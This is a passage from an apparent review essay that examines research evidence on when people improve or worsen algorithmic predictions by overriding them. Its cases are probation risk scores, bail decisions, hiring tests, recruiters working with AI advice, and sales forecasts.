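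Ansbro (2010), in *Nuts and Bolts of Risk Assessment*, found that when practitioners' judgement conflicted with the score, they were more willing to override a low score than a high one. They were reluctant to lower the assessed risk of people convicted of sex offences even when all the evidence favoured it. But they would lower other people's assessed risk on flimsy evidence, which caution alone would not explain.

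Staff without a risk tool also seem to lean towards stricter decisions. *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment* (Harris, 2006) cites a comparison of three jails. Staff at the two jails that used a risk tool recommended 51% of the people they assessed for a halfway house, while staff at the jail that relied on subjective judgement recommended 16%. The jails may have held different kinds of people, which could explain some of the gap.

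A service that is worried about missing reoffenders could lower the cut-offs for everyone, like the hospital that is worried about missing illnesses. Overrides raise the risk level only for people an officer happens to worry about. Unnecessary supervision can also do harm. McCafferty points to research suggesting that young people may commit more crime if staff treat them as riskier than they are.

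In the federal data, Cohen and colleagues found that over half of officers' written reasons for discretionary overrides concerned factors the PCRA had already counted, so the officers were counting them twice. The most common reason was substance abuse, at 25%. Non-compliance and criminal history were also common, and the PCRA measures all three. The officers may have believed that the tool gave these factors too little weight, but most of these overrides were not based on the kind of new, decisive fact for which Kahneman made his exception.

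*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) found that overrides among 15,744 adults in Quebec were concentrated in a few combinations of circumstances. According to MHS's summary of the results, low-risk people serving a sentence for a violent or sexual crime who showed a hostile attitude were ten times more likely to have their risk level raised. Such a person could easily make a strong impression in an interview.

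Race was also associated with overrides, though not in a consistent direction. Parent and colleagues found that staff were more likely to raise the risk levels of Black youths than of White youths with the same initial level, whereas among adults in Ontario, being White was associated with upward overrides. The associations were small, but uneven bias of this kind can lower validity.

### Whether supervision or policy explains the drop

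Raising a person's risk level brings closer supervision, and if supervision prevents crime, a correct override will look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate among overridden people was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. The two rates have to match because they cover the same people, and they can't be used to estimate what the rate would have been with lighter supervision.

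Comparing people under the same level of supervision gives a better answer. Of those whom officers moved up to the high level by discretionary override, 21.7% had a new arrest, against about 37% of the matched people who scored as high risk. Because both groups were supervised at the high level, supervision could explain the gap only if it worked far better on the people officers had moved up. The conclusion that officers raised people too far is therefore fairly well supported. Supervision is a more serious problem for the comparison with people left at the original level, because closer supervision of the people moved up may have hidden some real extra risk that officers had spotted.

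Closer supervision can also make overrides look better than they are. An officer who sees someone every week will learn of more offences than one who sees him every few months, and a new arrest seems to confirm the decision to raise his risk level. The federal study left out technical violations, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Without an experiment that varies supervision separately from the risk level, we can't tell which effect is larger.

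The objection that some overrides were never meant as predictions is stronger. Papp and colleagues found that court staff often justified overrides by a young person's treatment needs or the seriousness of the offence. Some federal officers raised people's risk levels because a court had ordered location monitoring, which means more work for the officer whatever the risk. Frechette and Lussier likewise attribute overrides to the difference between predicting risk and managing it. Like the judge who releases a defendant out of mercy, these officers may not have been disputing the prediction. The largest federal drop, from 0.66 to 0.51, is mainly evidence against a blanket policy, which the administration has since changed so that officers must complete a background investigation before they assign a level. Only the discretionary overrides can support Kahneman's claim, and even some of those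 were made for reasons unrelated to risk.

A 2012 Canadian study of about 26,000 people, which both Cohen and colleagues and MHS cite, found that overrides also made the tool worse at predicting sexual reoffending. This is evidence against a possible defence of the sex-offence policy, that it aims to prevent new sex crimes while the federal study counted arrests of every kind.

Finally, staff choose which cases to override, so the overridden cases are not a random sample. We can still judge the overrides that staff made, because each person's adjusted level is compared with that person's original level. But we cannot infer from these results how accurate the same officers would be if they could override only one case in fifty, or if they could move a score by a point or two instead of a whole level. The federal records also include only the overrides that a supervisor approved, and the rejected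 requests may have been worse.

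## Judges who depart from bail recommendations

A court can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on bail, since he has no chance to miss a court date and little chance to commit a crime. A probation service can observe nearly everyone it scores, because most of them live in the community. When a judge releases someone the algorithm would detain, we can later see how that person behaved, but when she detains someone the algorithm would release, we can't tell directly whether the override was a mistake.

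Researchers cannot observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which they call the selective labels problem. They cannot solve it by assuming that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score, because a judge with useful private information would detain the riskier people at each score. The assumption rules out the skill that researchers want to measure, so it would make her detentions look needless.

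### Comparing strict and lenient judges

A better solution uses the way courts assign cases. Where the judge is whoever is on shift, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the people a lenient judge releases show how some of a strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

Suppose an algorithm would release everyone with a score of 5 or below. One judge releases 80% of these defendants, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. A more lenient colleague releases 90%, and 13% of those commit misconduct. If the trend is linear, releasing all of them, including those both judges detained, would produce a misconduct rate of 14%, which is an estimate of how the algorithm would have done on its own. Repeating this with other cut-offs estimates the algorithm's misconduct rate at other release rates.

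Researchers can compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Without this step, a judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does but released fewer of them would have a lower misconduct rate without predicting any better. She would also depart from many recommendations only because she is stricter.

The method works only if cases are assigned close to randomly and the trend also holds for defendants whom even lenient judges detain. It also assumes that judges care only about misconduct. A judge who detains a safe defendant to punish him will look like a poor predictor. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Release conditions, such as drug treatment, must also not change behaviour much. Otherwise a judge could have a low misconduct rate because her conditions work, not because she predicts well.

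### A model of New York's judges

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues analysed bail decisions in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on the defendants' records and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, reports that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained would have behaved if released.

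The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk rather than just from the riskiest people. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, so they often released high-risk people with minor charges and detained low-risk people with serious ones.

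Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg did with psychologists, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. They concluded that inconsistency worsened the judges' decisions more than private information improved them.

In a later analysis of the same data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes was clearly an improvement, but whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one valued the outcomes. Neither analysis directly tests overrides, because the researchers built their models after the decisions were made and the judges never saw the predictions.

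### Sixty-two judges who saw the recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's advice. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, got a recommendation of detention. All others got a recommendation of release, often with a condition such as regular check-ins.

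The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, including a detailed description of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges knew. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so other motives should matter less here than in most courts.

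Angelova and colleagues counted an override whenever a defendant's release or detention differed from the recommendation. Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Some of these overrides may have been accidental, because a defendant who could not pay his bail counted as detained even if the judge meant to release him and misjudged what he could afford.

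On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The standard error is about 6 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20%. The estimates for individual judges are even noisier, which makes it harder to limit overrides to the judges who are good at them.

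The most surprising result is that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. It is also much less certain than the others, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the court had released everybody. Since the court released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those it detained, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and the true figure could easily be as high as 15.9%, in which case the judges as a group did about as well as chance.

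The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they analysed defendants separately by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, the share was at least 74% in every analysis. 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model. These results all depend on comparing strict and lenient judges. Without that comparison, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

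### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contained the rest, so it is larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Overrides by the weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, while those by the stronger group lowered it by 1.5 points.

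The stronger judges departed from the recommendation about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this could be a coincidence, since so many traits were tested on only 62 judges.

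The researchers then fitted a model to each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. If New York's judges also varied in this way, the average result that Kleinberg and colleagues found could include some judges whose private information improved their decisions more than their inconsistency worsened them.

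Part of this contrast is an artefact, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same misconduct rates they then tried to explain. A judge who had a lucky run would land in the stronger group and appear to beat her own model. But luck cannot explain all of the contrast, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

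The groups used the extra facts in the report differently. Weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely than the stronger judges to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by a pretrial officer as a danger to others, both of which predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

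These habits explain only a small part of the weaker judges' poor results. A model of their decisions based on the algorithm's inputs and the extra facts accounted for about 1 of their 3.5 points of additional misconduct. The rest came from departures the model could not predict, as we would expect if noise were the main problem. But the judges may also have consistently misread something the researchers did not record.

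One source of noise was recent events, which can make the same judge treat the same defendant differently from one week to the next. Angelova and colleagues studied what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge had usually not released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendants. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal. They fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 among the stronger ones, but each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive rather than conclusive.

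Better predictions may explain only part of the stronger judges' success. These judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. The weaker judges relied more on money bail, and did particularly badly when they used it. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage came from managing risk well. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention does not do this.

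### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reached a conclusion much more favourable to judges in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Many American courts use the PSA, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, this was either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

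The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In the other half, the researchers calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the judge.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
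| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations from 70% to 75.5%. To test whether it also made their decisions more accurate, the researchers looked at two kinds of error. A missed arrest is a signature bond for someone who then has a new arrest, and needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Needless bail can't be observed directly. But because the trial was randomised, the cases with and without the PSA include about the same share of people who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. If judges who see the PSA give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be setting needless bail for fewer.

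Neither kind of error changed significantly, so there is no sign from the trial that the PSA helped, but the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The standard error for the overall error rate was 3.6 points, and Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate in the study's supporting information that they would have only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change with 2,000 cases. They also found no significant evidence that judges who saw the PSA were overriding it correctly.

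The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate its error rates only as ranges. Judges released 195 people for whom the PSA would have recommended cash bail, so we know how those people behaved after release. Judges also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA would have recommended release, and their behavior on a signature bond is unknown. If more than 89 of the 195 had no new arrest, following the PSA would have led to more needless bail than the judges' decisions did, even if all 89 of the judges' bails were needless.

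The results for the algorithm alone, compared with judges who had not seen it, were as follows:

- It would have set needless bail significantly more often.
- It did not differ significantly in missed arrests.
- Its overall error rate was significantly higher for non-white defendants, but not for defendants as a whole.
- Judges were significantly better overall if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed arrest. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the algorithm was not significantly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

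The threshold of 1.78 applies to new arrests of any kind. In a 2024 draft, Ben-Michael and colleagues give thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. If the two errors are equally bad, only the result for violent crime clearly favours the judges. The abstract's statement that replacing judges with the algorithm "yields worse classification performance" is therefore too broad.

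The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, by giving it the PSA's inputs and asking it to choose between cash bail and release. It, too, was harsher than the judges, and it had a higher overall error rate. This result is only weak evidence about newer models, or about what a model could do with the full case file.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies differ most importantly in how they treat strictness. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin trial evaluates the PSA's recommendations as issued, and the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen it set cash bail in 25%. A stricter rule will tend to produce more unnecessary cash bail even if the score behind it ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does. Dane County could have changed its formula to recommend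 cash bail in only 25% of cases, and the trial does not show whether the algorithm or the judges would have made better decisions then.

A further comparison in the supporting information supports this reading. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges with a rule of never setting cash bail, which involves no prediction. The rule clearly beat the judges once needless bail was counted as roughly twice as bad as a missed arrest, nearly the same ratio at which the judges clearly beat the algorithm. On this measure, with these weights, the more lenient option did better each time.

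The studies differ in other ways too. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool with data on its own defendants, whereas the PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere. Angelova and colleagues looked at whether a defendant was released, and counted both missed court dates and new arrests. The main Wisconsin results cover only whether the judge set cash bail, which some defendants paid, and count only new arrests. The Wisconsin judges also decided at a hearing, where they may have learned more than the mid-Atlantic judges could from a written report. The Wisconsin trial has the advantage of real randomisation and does not need to extend a trend to unseen defendants, but its estimates have wide ranges.

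A second trial of the PSA, in Utah, confirms how much depends on local strictness. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in which judges worked only from documents. This time the judges were harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation set cash bail in about 80% of cases, compared with about 72% for judges who had. Whether that change was an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the harms of cash bail and of crime, and the PSA looks better as the weight on cash bail increases.

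The Utah judges seemed to know something that the recommendation left out, though it may only have been differences in criminal record that the PSA's scores already reflect. The recommendation divides defendants into only two broad groups, so records can differ within each. Among defendants whom the PSA would have released, 9.8% of those the judges also released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Where the PSA did not recommend release, the rates were 17.4% and 23.1%. These figures are for judges who had not seen the PSA. As Imai and colleagues point out, raw rates like these don't show what the defendants given cash bail would have done without it.

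### Motives other than accuracy

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing her view of the risk. Alex Albright, an economist, studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that recommendations affected judges' choices separately from the predictions behind them. She argues that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a man commits a violent crime after being released, the judge can point to the recommendation if it favored release, but otherwise the blame is hers. Fear of blame probably also leads probation officers to raise risk scores, but here a recommendation can make officials more lenient.

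The mid-Atlantic data are consistent with this. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that line have almost the same risk, so most of the drop must be a reaction to the label. That reaction could still be sincere, because the displayed score also rises from 5 to 6 there, and a busy judge may take that for a large difference in risk. Fear of blame can't be the judges' only motive, because they released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

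If Albright is right, judges who follow an algorithm more often have not necessarily learned anything from it. Some overrides that look like bad predictions may also be self-protection. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant after a widely reported murder may know that the defendant's risk has not changed.

Judges can weigh more considerations in sentencing than in bail decisions, because they may legitimately consider punishment and mercy as well as risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to help judges divert low-risk people from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they found that departures from the tool's advice were related to age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences. Judges were especially lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend.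 This leniency is an error if the aim is to predict crime, but many people think the young deserve less punishment for the same offence.

Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from the tool's advice. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice would suggest, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret as a possible sign of bias. Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the tool's advice on diversion. Sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher. The departures therefore did some good on reoffending, but they worked against Virginia's aim in adopting the tool, which was to keep low-risk people out of prison.

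## Overrides in hiring, sales forecasting and pricing

Like bail courts, employers can't see how the people they turned down would have done, so a recruiter who rejects a strong applicant will rarely learn that it was a mistake.

### Recruiters who depart from a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) avoids this gap by comparing recruiters who often went against a job test's recommendations with recruiters who seldom did. The study, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018, covers 15 firms that hire people for simple individual work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Turnover was a constant problem for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

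The firms bought an online test that asks applicants about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work, then rates them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 11% longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 20% longer than those rated red. Firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, and it lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

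Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each unhired green applicant when a recruiter hired a yellow from the same pool, and one for each unhired yellow or green when she hired a red. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with that pool. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and one yellow. Eight greens remain unhired, so hiring the yellow counts as eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so her exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

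When recruiters at the same site hired from similar pools, those with higher exception rates picked people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter. By this estimate, a firm whose recruiters were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than a firm whose recruiters were all at the 90th. Sites with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test.

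The people hired by recruiters who made more exceptions left sooner, which suggests that the recruiters weren't acting mainly on useful information the test missed. They may have been looking for fast workers rather than loyal ones. The researchers checked this using output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. They found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people, and the data rule out all but a very small gain.

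Bad luck with applicants is a more serious alternative explanation. If the greens in a pool happen to be weak, hiring a yellow may be the right choice, even if the new worker leaves early by the site's usual standards. But the typical recruiter hired from 18 pools, and over that many pools one recruiter is unlikely to keep getting worse greens than a colleague at the same site. The records also don't show who received an offer, so a green who turned the job down looks the same as one the recruiter rejected. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where a recruiter is less likely to run out of greens.

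Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, an estimate too noisy to mean much. These comparisons probably make the test look slightly better than it is, because someone who still wants the job a month later may have few other options and so be more likely to stay.

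The study didn't assign discretion at random, and recruiters who make many exceptions may also be worse at other parts of their jobs, such as explaining what the work is like. The results also don't show that a firm would do best with no exceptions. Recruiters who made few exceptions may have been using good information, so Hoffman and colleagues mention a cap as an alternative to a ban. They also expect judgement to be more useful in skilled jobs and when managers work with the people they hire. The recruiters in this study generally didn't work with their hires, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong.

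### Combining the same facts about applicants

Many older studies of more skilled jobs have examined how well experts predict when they combine the facts themselves. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and one or more experts predicted the same outcome from test scores, interviews, exercises and similar material. The experts knew the job and organisation, and often had more information than the formula.

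| Outcome | Validity of the formula | Validity of expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas predict job performance much better than experts do. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that when an employer hires three in ten applicants, having experts rather than a formula combine the information about each applicant can lose a quarter of the correct decisions that the selection procedure would otherwise add. Among the 25 samples whose results they list, experts beat the formula in only one, a group of 38 students.

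Some of the formula's advantage comes from fitting its weights to the same people whose outcomes it then predicts. Under the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. The experts made their predictions without seeing the formula's, so they were not overriding it. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) write that practitioners still seldom use a formula to combine what they know about applicants.

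### What an interview adds

*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether talking to someone reveals things a formula misses, as many employers would say it does. In the study, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one term. They also knew the student's past average, which the researchers had told them was the best predictor available. Most then made a second prediction, about a student they had not met.

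The students' predictions had a validity of 0.31 with an interview and 0.61 without one. Past grades alone would have given 0.65. The interview therefore led the students to override a good predictor with an impression, much as a manager might. Dana and colleagues attribute the lower validity to dilution, the tendency of irrelevant details to draw attention away from useful ones.

In some interviews, the student being interviewed secretly answered yes-or-no questions at random for the second half, using a rule based on the first letters of each question's last two words. Interviewers didn't notice, and they rated these interviews as just as informative as the genuine ones. Their predictions were no less accurate. When the researchers described the set-up to another 169 students, 57% said they would rather have a random interview than none.

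The loss of accuracy is less certain than the misplaced confidence. The first experiment used only seven grade averages, so one or two unusual students could have changed the result considerably. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recordings instead of asking the questions, and validity was about the same with an interview (0.28) as without (0.26). Past grades were a weaker guide for this group (0.37), so there was less accuracy for an interview to reduce.

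Professionals seem to have the same problem. In *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (2016), Kausel Vecchiola, Culbertson and Madrid gave people responsible for hiring either standardised test results alone or those results plus information from an unstructured interview. Those with the interview information were more overconfident in their predictions of job performance, and Scientific American reports that they were also less accurate. These findings concern unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind. Interviewers who ask everyone the same questions do somewhat better.

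### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports one of the few experiments in which professionals saw an algorithm's recommendation before making a hiring decision. He paid 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether the applicants' mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the right answers.

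Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AI systems, and those with a system were told in their instructions how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| Help | AI alone | Recruiters | Followed the AI | Time per application |
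|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters who had the better AI lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy by overriding it. Those with the perfect AI knew it was right more than 99% of the time and still overrode it in 15% of cases. Dell'Acqua emphasises a much smaller effect, that recruiters did worse with the better AI than with the weaker one. On yes-or-no decisions, that difference is one percentage point and far from significant (p = 0.52). It reaches borderline significance only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were.

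His explanation for the lower effort is that checking an application takes work, and a recruiter will do it only if the AI's advice leaves enough doubt. A better AI leaves less doubt, so recruiters check less and miss some errors they could have caught. In his mathematical model, anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, so less effort is guaranteed to lower accuracy. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so their effort helped far less than the model assumes.

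The timings don't quite fit the image of falling asleep either. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. It was the group with the weaker AI that behaved differently, by taking ten seconds longer, and even they ended up no more accurate than their AI. (Their 53% is also hard to square with the other figures. To match the AI while reversing almost half of its calls, they would have had to correct about 95% of its errors.)

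Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Dell'Acqua's and would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that the instructions gave different verbal descriptions of the two systems, as well as different percentages. They said one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have changed how hard recruiters worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

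More experienced recruiters did not generally make better overrides. The perfect AI raised their accuracy by only 11 points, compared with about 17 for less experienced recruiters, because they were less willing to follow it. With the weaker AI, however, they gained slightly more than the less experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the same survey that programmers had used to develop the two imperfect systems, so the recruiters probably had little or no private information. Real recruiters may sometimes have more.

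### Sales forecasts

Company planners often have information that forecasting software lacks. The software extrapolates from past sales, and a committee then adjusts the forecast for a promotion, a lost customer or a change in the weather. These adjustments are easier to judge than hiring decisions, because both the original and adjusted forecasts can be compared with actual sales.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often went in the wrong direction. The figures in the table come from an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), which covers three manufacturers with monthly forecasts and a retailer with weekly ones. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the averages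 leave out the most extreme cases.

| Adjustment | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, down | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, up | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, down | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy at both the manufacturers and the retailer, which is some of the clearest evidence so far against a blanket rule that people should leave a model's predictions alone. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error slightly but raised the average error, so a minority of very bad adjustments must have outweighed many small improvements. At the retailer, planners who raised a forecast were right about the direction only about half the time.

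Measuring errors as percentages exaggerates the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. This doesn't affect how often planners picked the wrong direction. The retailer's software was also poor. Repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners, so part of the gain from downward adjustments came from correcting a bad forecast.

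Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction than smaller ones. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. At the retailer the shares were 61% and 36%. Larger changes also tended to improve accuracy more, even though they carry more of a person's noise into the forecast. Planners presumably make big changes when they know of something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones when they just feel that the number looks wrong. Fildes and colleagues recommend leaving the forecast alone when the information is unreliable.

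Even well-founded increases often went too far. After an upward adjustment, the final forecast was higher than actual sales 66% of the time at the manufacturers and 83% of the time at the retailer. Noise alone would cause some overshooting, because a committee that raises the forecasts it feels best about will tend to pick those it has overestimated. But noise should also make downward adjustments go too far, and those were close to balanced, with the final forecast too high 46% of the time at the manufacturers and 54% at the retailer. The difference suggests that planners tend to be optimistic, as Fildes and colleagues argue.

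Planners who raise forecasts may not all expect higher sales. Running out of stock and overstocking have different costs, and managers may punish one mistake more than the other. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier survey of product managers at a multinational, in which 92% thought office politics influenced their forecasts. When a planner raises a forecast to please the sales department, the error is deliberate, but the company still ends up with too much stock.

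### Prices, and what separates good overrides from bad

Overrides of prices are harder to evaluate than overrides of forecasts. If a store manager charges $12 when the software recommended $10, the retailer can't observe what it would have sold at $10. Stocking decisions have a milder version of this problem, since a shop can't sell what it didn't order. The before-and-after comparison used for forecasts won't work here, so a retailer would have to let managers override the software for some randomly chosen products and not for others, then compare profits.

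In hiring and forecasting, access to new information seems to matter most. Planners improved forecasts when they had news that past sales could not reflect, and Fildes and colleagues report similar results from experiments when the news was reliable. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no such news and lowered the accuracy of a good AI. An interview also supplies new facts, but the students did worse with one, so the information has to be relevant enough to outweigh the distraction.

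The evidence that fast feedback improves overrides is weaker. A lack of feedback would explain why recruiters who never work with their hires keep making poor exceptions. Yet the retailer's planners saw results every week and did worse with upward adjustments than manufacturers who saw results every month. At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments made after one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, close to the overall rate of 32%. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Fildes and colleagues describe, people kept making needless adjustments even though the screen showed that these were lowering accuracy and costing them money.

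That experiment also counts against the idea that people only need a reason to care about accuracy, and so does Dell'Acqua's study, in which a bonus did not stop recruiters from overriding a perfect AI. Incentives may matter more when they reward inaccuracy, as they can in a sales department. None of these studies varied information, feedback and incentives separately, and the settings differ in many other ways, including how good the algorithm was. The pattern is reasonably strong for information but little more than a guess for feedback and incentives.

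## Noise, mood and other influences unrelated to the case

A planner who trims a forecast because the number looks wrong might have left it alone on another day. This inconsistency is part of what Kahneman meant when he called impressions noisy. A larger part seems to be steady disagreement between people, which doesn't depend on mood.

### Three kinds of noise

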